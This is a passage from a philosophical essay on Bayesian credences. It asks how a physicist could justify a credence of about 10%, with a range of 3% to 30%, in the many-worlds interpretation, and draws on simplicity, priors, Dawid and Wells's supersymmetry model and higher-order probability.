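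People also mean different things by "simple". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of things it postulates. Many-worlds looks elegant because it keeps the Schrödinger equation and adds nothing. It has an enormous number of worlds, but they are all the same kind of thing, and philosophers usually judge parsimony by the number of kinds. Bohmian mechanics has a single world, but it adds particles and a guiding equation to the same wavefunction. If many-worlds needs an extra principle to get the Born rule, it loses some of its advantage in elegance.

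### Is simplicity a sign of truth?

Bas van Fraassen thinks simplicity is a practical virtue. Simple theories are easier to use and may help scientists find theories that fit the observations, but he sees no reason to think they are more likely to be true about unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling it "surely absurd" to think the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. He makes an exception for people with certain metaphysical or religious views, but scientists don't normally accept such views as reasons.

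The encyclopedia includes some evidence for his view. The philosopher Milena Ivanova points out that the Kaluza-Klein theory, an attractive attempt at unification, failed, while the less attractive Standard Model of particle physics succeeded. In a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people chose between one disease and a combination of two to explain a patient's symptoms. Most preferred the single disease until they learned that the combination was ten times more common. People seem to like simple explanations even when they have good evidence for a complicated one.

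Richard Swinburne replies that, as a basic principle of reason, simplicity is evidence of truth. But as the encyclopedia observes, such a defense is hard to distinguish from no defense.

A better reply doesn't require the world to be simple. Suppose the physicist gives one simple theory a credence of 0.10 and divides the other 0.90 equally among 1,000 complicated ones. She thinks the world is probably complicated, yet she is about 111 times as confident in the simple theory as in any particular complicated one. If there are infinitely many possible theories, she can't give them all the same positive credence, because the total would exceed 1. And if only finitely many theories are as simple as any given one, her credences must eventually become tiny as the theories get more complicated.

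This gives her a reason to distrust a very complicated conspiracy. But it doesn't determine how quickly her credences should fall, so she can't use it to decide between many-worlds and the Bohmian approach, which are both fairly simple.

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), Hutter proves a version of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the observations. The proof counts programs of a long fixed length L. A theory of l bits leaves L − l bits free, so about 2^(L − l) of these programs are equivalent to it. Shorter theories therefore have more equivalent programs, and an observer placed at random among the programs should expect the shortest theory that fits her observations to predict best. But the proof assumes that every computable universe exists and that our place among them is random. Someone who doubts that simpler theories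 are more likely to be true has little reason to accept either assumption.

The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws higher priors, so he gave straight lines a higher probability than parabolas. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that a straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the broader family must be at least as probable. Jeffreys's rule works if one compares straight lines only with parabolas that curve. Similarly, a physicist can't use simplicity to give many-worlds a higher credence than "the wavefunction never collapses", because many-worlds entails that claim.

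Van Fraassen also objects to people who update on the evidence and then raise their credence in a theory because it explains the evidence well. This second adjustment is incoherent. The physicist can stay coherent by counting simplicity only once, in her prior, but that doesn't show that simplicity deserves any weight. *Antirealism in sheep's clothing* (2025) points out that people need such virtues to choose between quantum interpretations because they can't do so from the data alone, although it is open to question whether all these virtues are signs of truth.

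### Past success and fit with other theories

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that preferring theories with fewer entities is reasonable only when facts about the particular subject support it, so the preference's past success in one field doesn't justify it in another. An example from biology shows how the preference can mislead. Darwin and Wallace held that regions separated by natural barriers have different species because species spread and then evolve. In the 1950s Léon Croizat attributed the same pattern to geological changes, including the movement of continents. Croizat's theory postulated more than theirs, although the continental movement it included is real.

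The record in fundamental physics is also mixed. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (King 2025) argues that conditions in particle physics used to favor working on beautiful, simple and general theories but now favor complicated models with a narrow scope, partly because physicists have made no new discoveries since the Higgs boson. The argument is about what to work on rather than what to believe, but it still weakens any appeal to an unbroken run of success.

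Even if simple theories had always succeeded in the past, that record would not settle which of several theories is true when they all make the same predictions. Scientists know that a simple theory succeeded if later observations agreed with it and not with its rivals, and no observation can do this for theories with identical predictions. Special relativity is a common example, because it replaced a theory that made much the same predictions but also included an undetectable ether. Physicists preferred special relativity, but no later experiment confirmed that the undetectable ether was absent. Special relativity also had advantages other than simplicity, such as greater unity.

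Fit with other theories is a more promising basis for a prior, because those theories have evidence of their own. Relativity, for example, gives physicists a reason to doubt that anything has instantaneous effects at a distance. Suppose Bohmian mechanics, spontaneous collapse and the versions of Copenhagen with a physical collapse all involve such effects. If the physicist gives these options credences of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, her credence that instantaneous effects exist must be at least 0.25. If relativity convinces her that it should be only 0.10, she has to lower the three credences until they total no more than 0.10.

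However, the standard versions of these theories also predict that nobody can use the effects to send a signal, so the fact that nobody has seen such a signal doesn't count against them. She would have to believe that relativity limits what happens in nature as well as what people can observe, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the data.

Another advantage of many-worlds, according to its supporters, is that it adds nothing to the mathematics of quantum mechanics, which should make it easier to extend to quantum field theory. If the physicist has already used the long failure to find a Bohmian field theory as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, she shouldn't also lower the Bohmian prior for the same reason, because that would count the evidence twice.

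### Dividing credence equally

If none of these considerations seems convincing, the physicist could apply the principle of indifference and give every option the same credence. Her credences would then depend on how she lists the options, even though nothing about the world changes with the list. Many-worlds gets 20% on a list of five interpretations, 12.5% on a list of eight, and 50% if the only options are "many-worlds" and "something else". If she lists 96 possible Bohmian guiding laws separately, along with the other four interpretations, the Bohmian approach gets 96% in total.

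Adlam and Barandes explain that equal shares make sense when a process picks among the options without favoring any of them. For example, having 43 red marbles in a jar of 100 gives "red" a probability of 43% only if someone picks a marble in a way that doesn't depend on its color. No such process picked the true interpretation of quantum mechanics, so there is no similar justification for giving each interpretation on a list an equal share.

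Some philosophers have tried to derive indifference from the Principal Principle, which says roughly that people's credences should match the objective chances they know about. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) argues that the derivation fails. In any case, the physicist doesn't know of any objective chance that many-worlds is true.

The catch-all makes a large difference too. If she sets aside a credence c for it and divides the rest equally among n interpretations, each gets

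(1 − c) ÷ n

| Credence in the catch-all | Each of five interpretations | Each of eight interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.088 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.031 |

The credence in many-worlds varies from about 3% to 20% without any change in the evidence. Leaving out the catch-all means being certain that physicists have already thought of the right answer. Van Fraassen warns that the best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot.

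A catch-all also helps when someone proposes a new idea. Suppose a physicist invents a ninth interpretation that deserves a credence of 0.05. If the catch-all had 0.30, it can fall to 0.25 and the credence in many-worlds can stay the same. If credence were split equally among the listed interpretations with no catch-all, every new proposal would lower the credence in the old ones, even if it provided no evidence about them.

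### Why the credence should be above 0

A person with a credence of 0 in a claim can never raise it by Bayes' rule, because 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0. If the physicist gave spontaneous collapse a credence of 0, even an unmistakable signal in a dark-matter detector wouldn't change her mind. If she gave it a credence of one in a million, evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten million would bring her to odds of about 10 to 1 in favor.

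For this reason, many Bayesians reserve a credence of 0 for contradictions and other impossibilities. The rule needs an exception for quantities that can take infinitely many values. The physicist can give a positive credence to every range of collapse strengths, but not to every exact strength.

The rule applies to many-worlds because Deutsch's test could in principle favor it over physical collapse. The case for the rule is weaker for the choice between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, since no observation will change those odds. But it would still be strange for her to be certain that a claim is false when she can't find a contradiction in it or an observation against it.

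None of this brings her anywhere near 10%. A credence of one in a trillion obeys the rule just as well.

### Why "it can't be ruled out" is not enough

Suppose an anonymous donor gives a painting to the museum in a city of a million people. A journalist with no clues suggests that the donor was a certain plumber, because nobody can rule the plumber out. The same is true of almost everyone else in the city, so it gives no reason to single out the plumber. To raise the probability that it was the plumber from one in a million to 10%, the journalist would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 111,000.

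This mistake, sometimes called "privileging the hypothesis", is giving serious attention to a possibility without any evidence that singles it out from many others. It can also make a person's credences incoherent. If the physicist gave 10% to every theory that nobody can rule out, and eleven of them were mutually incompatible, her credences in those eleven would add up to 110%.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), David Thorstad criticizes a similar move in arguments about very high stakes, where people give a surprising claim a probability such as 1% without substantial new evidence. He thinks they should support the number with extensive argument. But a critic who gives the same claim one chance in a billion is also choosing a prior, and likewise needs to explain why the claim seems so implausible.

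Some supporters of many-worlds accuse believers in collapse of privileging a hypothesis. They say that physicists take collapse seriously only because of a historical accident, and that it would be unlike any other law of physics. This is a reasonable challenge to the prior for collapse. But physicists introduced collapse to explain why people see a single result, so they had a reason to consider it.

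*How much can we learn from other people's guesses* argues that if an answer is among someone's first guesses, that is some evidence that it is correct, and that the evidence may be substantial if there are many possible answers. Suppose there are 1,000 possible accounts of quantum mechanics, and a 30% chance that the first five that experts think of include the right one. Those five then have an average credence of 6%, instead of the 0.1% they would have if all 1,000 were equally likely. The 30% is invented, but the example shows how a credence of a few percent could come from a judgment about how good scientists are at thinking of the right theory.

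### A worked example from particle physics

In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), the philosopher of science Richard Dawid and the physicist James Wells use a judgment of this sort to estimate reasonable credences in a speculative theory. According to supersymmetry, each known kind of particle has a heavier partner that nobody has seen. In the low-energy version, experiments at energies not far above those of present colliders could reveal these partners. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN to find them, but it didn't.

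Dawid and Wells ask how confident someone should be that the theory is viable, rather than true. A viable theory agrees with all the data people could collect up to a certain energy. They divide the possibilities by whether nature has low-energy supersymmetry and whether it has grand unification, in which three of the fundamental forces are aspects of a single force. The four combinations cover every possibility, so the model needs no catch-all row. It allows for ideas nobody has had by giving each surprising fact a small probability of having an unknown explanation.

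They begin with how often theories succeed, and suggest a starting credence of 1% to 3% for a theory with no serious conceptual problems and no particular support yet. Their optimist and neutral physicist both start at 2.5%, meaning they expect one in 40 such theories to be viable. Their pessimist starts at a little over 1%. All three then raise their credence because the theory has symmetry, is linked to gravity and string theory, and could explain dark matter. The optimist and the neutral physicist end at 10%, and the pessimist at 5%.

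The next step is to say how probable each piece of evidence would be under each combination. These probabilities are the main figures before unknown explanations are added.

| Evidence | Neither | Supersymmetry only | Unification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strengths of three forces converge at high energy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 |
| No proton has been seen to decay | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
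| The Higgs boson is fairly light | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The colliders found no partner particles | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first row gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for "both" over "neither", but the possibility of an unknown explanation makes it much smaller. The optimist gives such an explanation a credence of 0.0125. The probability of the convergence under "neither" is therefore

0.0125 × 1 + 0.9875 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0135

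and the likelihood ratio is about 74. The pessimist gives an unknown explanation 0.05, which reduces the ratio to about 20. A coincidence can look almost impossible on the known theories, but its value as evidence is limited by how likely it is that somebody will explain it in another way.

Dawid and Wells also include how the known particles fit the groups that unification requires, and the huge gap between the energy scales of gravity and the weak nuclear force. Supersymmetry would make that gap less surprising. Physicists call this the naturalness argument. Dawid and Wells arrive at these credences in low-energy supersymmetry. The LHC column includes earlier null results from LEP2, the previous collider at CERN.

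| Person | Prior after the general arguments | Before LEP2 and the LHC | After the LHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Neutral physicist | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Neutral, but doubtful about naturalness | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The optimist and the neutral physicist have the same prior for supersymmetry. They disagree before the LHC only because they have different opinions about unknown explanations and about naturalness.

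The failure to find any partner particles lowers the credences only a little, partly because the LHC also found a light Higgs boson, which supersymmetry had made likely. Compared with "neither", and leaving out unknown explanations, the light Higgs boson favors supersymmetry by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, while the missing partners count against it by a factor of 2. Together they favor it slightly, by 1.5 to 1. The optimist's credence falls because the versions of supersymmetry that survived the LHC don't solve the naturalness problem, so the naturalness argument no longer supports supersymmetry.

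### What critics could dispute

The starting credence is the easiest number to dispute. Dawid and Wells didn't get it by counting 40 theories and finding that one succeeded, and physicists may disagree about which theories looked equally promising at the start. If a critic gave supersymmetry a credence of 0.01 after the general arguments, instead of 0.10, but agreed with the neutral physicist about everything else, the critic's credence after the LHC would be about 0.10, compared with the neutral physicist's 0.54.

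The figure of 0.5 for finding no partners is also open to question. It assumes that half the prior for low-energy supersymmetry belonged to "split" versions, in which many partners are too heavy for the LHC to find. Physicists proposed these versions in the early 2000s, after LEP2 had found no partners. A critic might suspect that they were partly a response to that failure, and give them a tenth of the prior instead of half. The neutral physicist's credence after the LHC would then be about 0.19.

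Evidence can lower the odds of a narrower hypothesis much more. Collider results up to early 2012 cut the odds of a tightly specified version of supersymmetry with fairly light partner particles by a factor of about 100. Someone who reports a credence in "supersymmetry" therefore has to say which versions they include.

It is also hard to estimate how likely the forces would be to converge without unification. Dawid and Wells sample force strengths evenly over a range and get a probability of 0.5% with one range and 4.7% with a narrower one, then use 0.1% in the model. They admit that no way of sampling is strictly defensible. If the neutral physicist used 4.7%, the likelihood ratio for "both" over "neither" would fall from about 38 to about 14.

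Dawid and Wells present their numbers as illustrations and don't recommend particular credences. Their more convincing result is that people should weigh evidence consistently. For example, someone who counts the failure to find superpartners heavily against supersymmetry shouldn't ignore the light Higgs boson that supports it.

### How far the model applies to interpretations

The physicist could borrow the model's first step and say that a serious, consistent proposal about fundamental physics deserves a starting credence of a few percent, and that the general arguments for many-worlds raise this to 10%. But "viable" is a much weaker claim than "true", and is close to "empirically adequate", for which her credence should be at least 0.40. Dawid and Wells note that someone could accept their starting credences and still, for philosophical reasons, have a very low credence in the theory's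 absolute truth.

Experiments can eventually show which speculative theories in particle physics were viable, so it makes sense to talk about their success rate. Nobody can calculate a success rate for interpretations that agree about every observation. If the physicist says that one in 40 of them is true, she is comparing many-worlds with theories that were tested in a way that it can't be.

Before the colliders, the evidence had multiplied the neutral physicist's odds for supersymmetry by about 20, but it doesn't change her odds between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics. Her 1-to-1 odds could come from two judgments that cancel out. She might favor many-worlds by 3 to 1 because it adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation, and count its trouble with the Born rule against it by the same factor. A critic can dispute either judgment more easily than a bare "10%".

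The colleague who gives many-worlds 60% has to make similar judgments. If the colleague gives the catch-all 20% and splits the remaining 20% equally among the other four interpretations, each gets 5%, which makes many-worlds 12 times as probable as any one of them. If the Bohmian and epistemic approaches really match many-worlds on every observation, the factor of 12 between many-worlds and each of them can't come from the data. It has to come from simplicity, fit with other theories or some other argument about priors.

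## What a range around a credence can mean

If the physicist's credence in many-worlds is 10%, it isn't also 3% or 30%, so her stated range of 3% to 30% must describe something other than that credence. Statistics has two familiar kinds of range.

### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball 100 times, putting it back each time, and gets 60 reds. If she began by treating every proportion as equally probable, her 95% credible interval for the share of red balls runs from about 0.50 to 0.69, which means she is 95% confident that the share lies in that range.

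For the same 100 draws, a common method gives a 95% confidence interval that also runs from about 0.50 to 0.69. But here the 95% describes the method. If people repeated the experiment with many urns, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. The calculation needs no prior. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, held that any particular interval either contains the true value or doesn't, so nobody should give a probability between 0 and 1 that it does.

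The two percentages can differ. Suppose an instrument always reads one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal probability, and a technician takes two readings. If they differ, she reports the value halfway between them, which must be right. If they agree, she subtracts one from the reading, which is right half the time. The readings differ half the time, so her method is right 75% of the time. But once she sees that the readings differ, she should be certain of her answer, not 75% confident.

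Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, thinks Neyman's rule is too strict. A patient who tests positive for flu either has it or doesn't, but her doctor still wants to know how probable it is. If the test detects 75% of cases and comes back negative for 98% of people without flu, and one patient in ten has flu, the probability is 81%. Lee argues that people can assign a probability to a particular confidence interval containing the true value in the same way, if they make clear what they mean by "probability". That seems reasonable, though the technician's 75% is of little use to her once she knows whether her readings differ.

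Both kinds of interval are ranges for a quantity, such as the share of red balls or the strength of spontaneous collapse. Many-worlds is either true or false, so it isn't a quantity. The physicist could write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and find the smallest set of values with a posterior probability of at least 95%. With 0.90 on "false" and 0.10 on "true", that set must include both values, so it rules out neither. It also doesn't resemble the range 3% to 30%.

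### Uncertainty about a chance

In the urn, the share of red balls is also the chance that the next ball will be red. People can be uncertain about that chance, so it makes sense to talk about the probability of a probability. The forum post *Ranges of Probabilities* compares an observer who has seen 6 red and 4 blue balls with one who has seen 60 red and 40 blue. According to the post, both should be 60% confident that the next ball will be red, because the mean of an observer's distribution always equals the observed frequency.

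That isn't quite right for the uniform prior that the post assumes, on which every share is equally probable at the start. The correct formula is a version of Laplace's rule of succession, whose history Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces back to Bayes, Price and Laplace. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) states it for a coin. For k red balls in n draws, it is

credence that the next ball is red = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

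To see why, imagine a line from 0 to 1. Someone puts a marker on it at random to set the share of red balls. Each draw is another random point, which counts as red if it falls below the marker. After ten draws there are 11 points on the line, including the marker, and 12 gaps around and between them. Before anyone knows where the points are, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap. If six draws were red, seven of the gaps are below the marker, so the credence that the next draw will be red is 7/12.

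| Draws so far | Credence that the next is red | After one more red | Change | 95% credible interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 red, 4 blue | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 | 8/13 ≈ 0.615 | 0.032 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 61/102 ≈ 0.598 | 62/103 ≈ 0.602 | 0.004 | 0.50 to 0.69 |

The post's main point still holds after the correction. The two observers have almost the same credence, but one more red ball changes the first observer's credence about eight times as much as the second's.

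Philosophers call the second observer's credence more resilient, meaning that the observer expects further evidence or thought to move it less. Resilience is related to what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the weight of an argument, which Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes as the quantity of relevant evidence in the argument's premises. Karl Popper saw a paradox in the fact that someone might have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads before seeing any tosses, and still have it after a million tosses, half of them heads. The credence stays the same, but the added evidence makes it more resilient.

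### Why a single bet needs only the mean

Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, describes a coin made in a dishonest gambler's basement. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the coin is fair, 10% confident that its chance of heads is 0.6, and 10% confident that it is 0.4. A ticket pays $100 if the coin lands heads. It would be worth $50 with a fair coin, $60 with the first kind of biased coin and $40 with the second. Its overall value is

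0.8 × $50 + 0.1 × $60 + 0.1 × $40 = $50

This is what the ticket would be worth with an ordinary coin. In general,

credence in heads = sum of (credence in each possible chance × that chance)

which is the mean of the distribution. The spread makes no difference, because the value of the ticket rises in direct proportion to the chance of heads, and the average of such values depends only on the average chance.

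In *Higher Order Probabilities*, Kyburg (2013) proves the same result for a choice among any number of acts. He also explains how someone whose credence differed from the mean could be made to lose money for certain. She might value the ticket at $45 when she thinks simply about heads, and at $50 when she thinks about the possible biases. Someone could then buy it from her for $45 and sell it back for $50, and she would lose $5 however the coin landed. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, because a single distribution over biases and outcomes contains the same information.

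The spread matters for several bets on the same coin, and for learning. Pearl imagines a defective machine that makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails and 2% fair. The credence that one of these coins will land heads on the first toss is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. The credence that it will land heads twice in a row is 0.49 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.495, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. If the first two tosses are a tail and a head, the coin must be fair. The credence in heads on the next toss is again 0.50, but now very resilient.

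Someone who is uncertain about a probability can put a distribution over it, but she might be uncertain about that distribution too. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why the second level should be certain if the first isn't. For a single bet, the extra uncertainty does no harm, because a third level would also average out to a single probability. But a physicist who says she is "80% sure it's between 3% and 30%" also has to defend the 80%.

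### Does many-worlds have an unknown chance?

In the urn, the true probability is the share of red balls. Many-worlds has no comparable true probability, because no known random process decided whether it would be true. The physicist's range of 3% to 30% therefore can't be read as bounds on such a probability.

If she assigned many-worlds a chance anyway, the chance would be 1 if many-worlds is true and 0 if it is false. Both numbers are outside her range, so on this reading the range is certain to be wrong.

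She also can't mean that her credence is itself an unknown quantity of the same kind. Pearl compares a credence to the reading on an imaginary thermometer that measures how certain someone is of a claim. A person has only one such state at a time, and it is unclear what a second thermometer, applied to the first, would measure. She might have trouble judging how certain she is and hesitate between 8% and 12%, but people who hesitate between 3% and 30% usually mean something more than that.

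### A forecast of her later credence

*Ranges of Probabilities* offers a better reading, using an example of two election forecasters. Alice gives a candidate a 36.5% chance of winning, and Bob says 30% to 43%. Alice objects that Bob can't be unsure what he believes. The post interprets Bob's range as a prediction of what he will believe after more news arrives. He can have a precise credence today and still expect it to change. The physicist might similarly have a credence of 0.10 now and expect it to end up between 0.03 and 0.30.

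The laws of probability limit such a forecast. Suppose she will learn whether some claim E is true, and will then update by Bayes' rule. Her expected later credence in many-worlds is

credence in E × credence in many-worlds given E
+ credence in not-E × credence in many-worlds given not-E

The first line equals her credence that many-worlds and E are both true. The second equals her credence that many-worlds is true and E is false. Together they cover every way many-worlds could be true, so they add up to her present credence, 0.10. She can expect her credence to move, but she can't expect it to rise on average. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* calls this principle conservation of expected evidence.

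If she thinks her credence will settle at one end of her range or the other, she must give about 74% probability to 0.03 and 26% to 0.30, because only that split averages 0.10.

The principle also limits how likely she can think a large rise is. If she gives probability q to reaching 0.50 or more, that possibility contributes at least 0.50 × q to her expected later credence. The total is only 0.10, so q can be at most 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20. In an essay about changes of opinion on AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the general version, which is that nobody should be more than 50% confident that a credence will double, or more than 10% confident that it will grow tenfold. Large falls can be much more likely. The physicist could be 90% confident that she will end at 0.02, as long as she gives the other 10% to ending at 0.82.

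#### How far could observations move her?

Only experiments on spontaneous collapse are likely to produce relevant data soon. Suppose they settle whether it occurs. If they find it, which she considers 5% likely, her credence in many-worlds falls to 0. If they rule it out, her credence rises from 10% to about 10.5% (0.10 ÷ 0.95). Neither result brings her credence near 30%, so the experiments can't explain why her range extends that high.

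She couldn't get that far even with every observation anyone could make. In the best case, the evidence would rule out everything except many-worlds and its empirically equivalent rivals, which now have a combined credence of 0.40. Her credence in many-worlds would then be 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, and no further observation could raise it.

If the only question is whether many-worlds or Bohmian mechanics is true, the forecast has no width, because no observation can change her odds. This makes her odds perfectly resilient, but it doesn't show that they are well supported. A credence can be resilient because a lot of evidence already supports it, or because no evidence bears on it.

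Pearl describes a medical case that suggests a different problem with the forecast reading. A patient arrives at a clinic where 10% of such patients have stomach cancer. A specialist may hesitate to act on that figure before asking questions, but feel ready to act on the same 10% afterwards, because no further question would change it much. If another patient refuses to answer any questions, the specialist's credence won't change either, but we wouldn't say that the refusal makes the 10% more secure.

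Pearl concludes that confidence in a probability depends on how varied the underlying possibilities are, whether or not anyone gets to investigate them. So a range might describe how the physicist's credence would differ under various assumptions, even if she never finds out which is correct. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) generalizes this way of getting higher-order probabilities from an ordinary probability model.

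### What further thought adds

People also change their credences by thinking. An example that Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, develops from the philosopher Jason Konek shows how. Amy knows that the post office delivered her package if and only if a certain enormous prime number ends in 1 or 3. The number is

2^82,589,933 − 1

A prime this large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Amy hasn't worked out which, so she has a credence of 0.50 that her package has arrived.

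She can do better without a supercomputer. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6. Dividing the exponent, 82,589,933, by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so this power ends in 2 and the prime ends in 1. After a minute's thought her credence should be close to 1, although she has made no new observation.

A perfectly coherent person would have known this from the start, since she would be certain of every logical truth. Real people often don't know what follows from what they already believe, so further thought can easily change their credences even when those credences are completely resilient to observation. The physicist may be in this position if she hasn't worked through the arguments about whether many-worlds can account for the Born rule, or whether Bohmian mechanics can be extended to quantum field theory.

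Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that a satisfactory account of the Born rule exists for many-worlds. If it does, she would have a credence of 0.31 in many-worlds, and if it doesn't, 0.03. Her present credence is then

0.25 × 0.31 + 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.10

This roughly reproduces her stated range and explains it. A critic can ask why she gives the account a 25% chance of existing, or why its absence wouldn't rule out many-worlds altogether.

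However, the range depends on which assumption she varies. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.20 to the claim that the wavefunction is real and never collapses, all of it split between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics. Her credence in many-worlds is 0.50 if that claim is true and 0 if it is false, so her range runs from 0 to 0.50. If she instead varies whether many-worlds itself is true, her range runs from 0 to 1. De Finetti had already noticed that people could produce any range they liked by choosing the right assumptions.

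Pearl tries to prevent this by allowing only causes of the event and of the observations at hand. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if a fair coin lands heads. Learning whether it rang would reveal how the coin landed, but the bell is an effect of the toss, so Pearl's rule excludes it and it doesn't make anyone less sure that the chance of heads is 50%. Nothing causes a fundamental law of physics to be true, so the rule doesn't help the physicist, who has to name the assumption herself.

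The rule about expected later credence also doesn't apply to thought in quite the same way. If she expects an hour of good reasoning to raise her credence, she has a reason to raise it now. But people can also predict that they will reason badly. If she is about to spend a year among enthusiastic supporters of many-worlds and expects their company to raise her credence to 0.30, she shouldn't raise it to 0.30 today unless she thinks their arguments will justify it.

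A forecast also needs a time limit, since an afternoon of reading would probably move her less than ten years of research. If she gives a time limit and a probability, such as 80%, other people could check her forecasting skill. She could make similar forecasts about many questions, study each one, and count how often her later credence fell inside the range. This works even if nobody finds out whether many-worlds is true.

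#### When resilience affects a decision

A single bet depends only on the mean, although resilience can still matter. In the hospital example, the quantum random-number generator cost $50 but was worth only 0.10 × $400 = $40 to the physicist, so she shouldn't pay for it.

Now suppose someone could first tell her whether a satisfactory account of the Born rule exists. There is a 25% chance that her credence would rise to 0.31, which would make the generator worth $124 and give her a gain of $74 from using it. If her credence fell to 0.03, she would simply do without it. She should therefore pay up to

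0.25 × $74 = $18.50

for the answer. A colleague with a perfectly resilient credence of 0.10 should pay nothing. In a 2026 thesis, Donskov argues more generally that people with less resilient credences should expect new evidence to be more valuable, so two people with the same credences and values may have to choose differently when they have a chance to investigate.

### Doubt about what the evidence supports

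The range might instead concern the evidential probability of many-worlds, which is how strongly the evidence supports it, whatever anyone believes. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) illustrates this with two tosses. The first toss, of a fair coin, determines whether the second will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. Once the first toss has happened, the objective chance that the second will be heads is 0 or 1. A person's credence in heads could be anything, but for someone who doesn't know which coin will be used, the evidential probability of heads is one half.

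Buchanan and Dogramaci go further and argue that a credence is a belief about evidential probability. On their view, the physicist has an ordinary belief that many-worlds is 10% likely. The number is part of what she believes, whereas on the usual view it describes her attitude.

Buchanan and Dogramaci base one argument on speech. Someone who says that rain is likely is fully asserting that rain is likely, not weakly asserting that it will rain. If her listeners trust her, they can believe exactly what she asserted. Another argument is that people find it very hard to tell whether their credence is 0.86 or 0.87, though they can feel exactly how much something hurts. Buchanan and Dogramaci explain this by saying that a belief can leave details open. An author can describe Sherlock Holmes as tall without deciding on his height, and there is then no exact height for readers to discover.

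On this reading, the physicist believes that the evidence makes many-worlds between 3% and 30% likely, but has no firm belief about where in that range the figure lies. Her "maybe 10%" is a tentative suggestion. Some philosophers would represent such an opinion by a set of probabilities, which is a separate and more controversial proposal.

But she may really have a credence of 0.10 and merely doubt that it is the right response to her evidence. This doubt is harder to describe if her credence already is a belief that the evidential probability is 10%. Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a meteorologist who knows that her data make rain either very likely or very unlikely. She also knows that a drug is preventing her from interpreting the data correctly, so her credence in rain is one half. They reply that she has two beliefs, one about how likely rain is given the weather data and another that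 is her credence. The evidence relevant to her credence plausibly includes what she knows about the drug.

The physicist could make the same distinction. She might think that the physics and the philosophical arguments, properly assessed, would support a figure anywhere from 3% to 30%, and that her total evidence, which includes her uncertainty about assessing them, supports 10%. Her range then describes what the physics and the arguments support, while her credence reflects her total evidence.

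Amy's package is a harder case for Buchanan and Dogramaci. Her evidence already determines the last digit of the prime, and she knows this. So she thinks the evidential probability that her package has arrived is either 0 or 1. Yet she seems to have a credence of 0.50. Many philosophers conclude that credences can't be beliefs about evidential probability.

Lennertz replies that Amy accepts, without believing, that the probability is 50%, as an engineer might use Newton's laws while believing Einstein's. He compares her to a diner who keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates a tip, and settles on $50 because her parking is about to run out. The diner knows her method didn't produce $50, but that figure lets her divide the bill. Similarly, Amy can use 50% to decide whether to ask a neighbor to look for the package.

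Lennertz leaves open whether accepting a probability counts as having a credence. He leans toward saying that it doesn't, so that Amy only acts as if she had a credence of 0.50. This saves the theory, but Amy is about as sure that the package has arrived as she is that a fair coin will land heads, and it seems odd to say that she has a credence only about the coin.

For many-worlds, there is a more basic doubt about whether a correct figure exists. The theory's evidential probability depends partly on how plausible it was before any evidence. Buchanan and Dogramaci think claims can have such intrinsic plausibility, though they allow that evidence may not always determine a precise probability. A subjective Bayesian, who allows any coherent prior, would say there is no correct figure for the physicist to be unsure about. If that is right, the physicist can still forecast her future credence,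 but she can't give a range for what the evidence supports.

### The spread among people

The physicist might only mean that most well-informed people would give many-worlds a credence between 0.03 and 0.30. Someone could check this by asking them for their credences. The colleague who says 60% would be an exception.

A range of credences across specialists describes the group, and its width needn't match how unsure any member is. If half of them had a credence of 0.01 and half had 0.99, the range would be very wide although each of them was nearly certain. If they all said 0.10 after a few minutes' thought, the range would have no width, but one good argument might move them all. The range also depends on who is polled, and a poll of only the Bielefeld conference would give a different one.

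Wide disagreement may still give her a reason to expect her own credence to change, since some of her colleagues may know an argument she hasn't heard. In that case, the spread of their credences helps her forecast her own future credence, but the range she forecasts may be narrower or wider than that spread.

### The humble cosmologist

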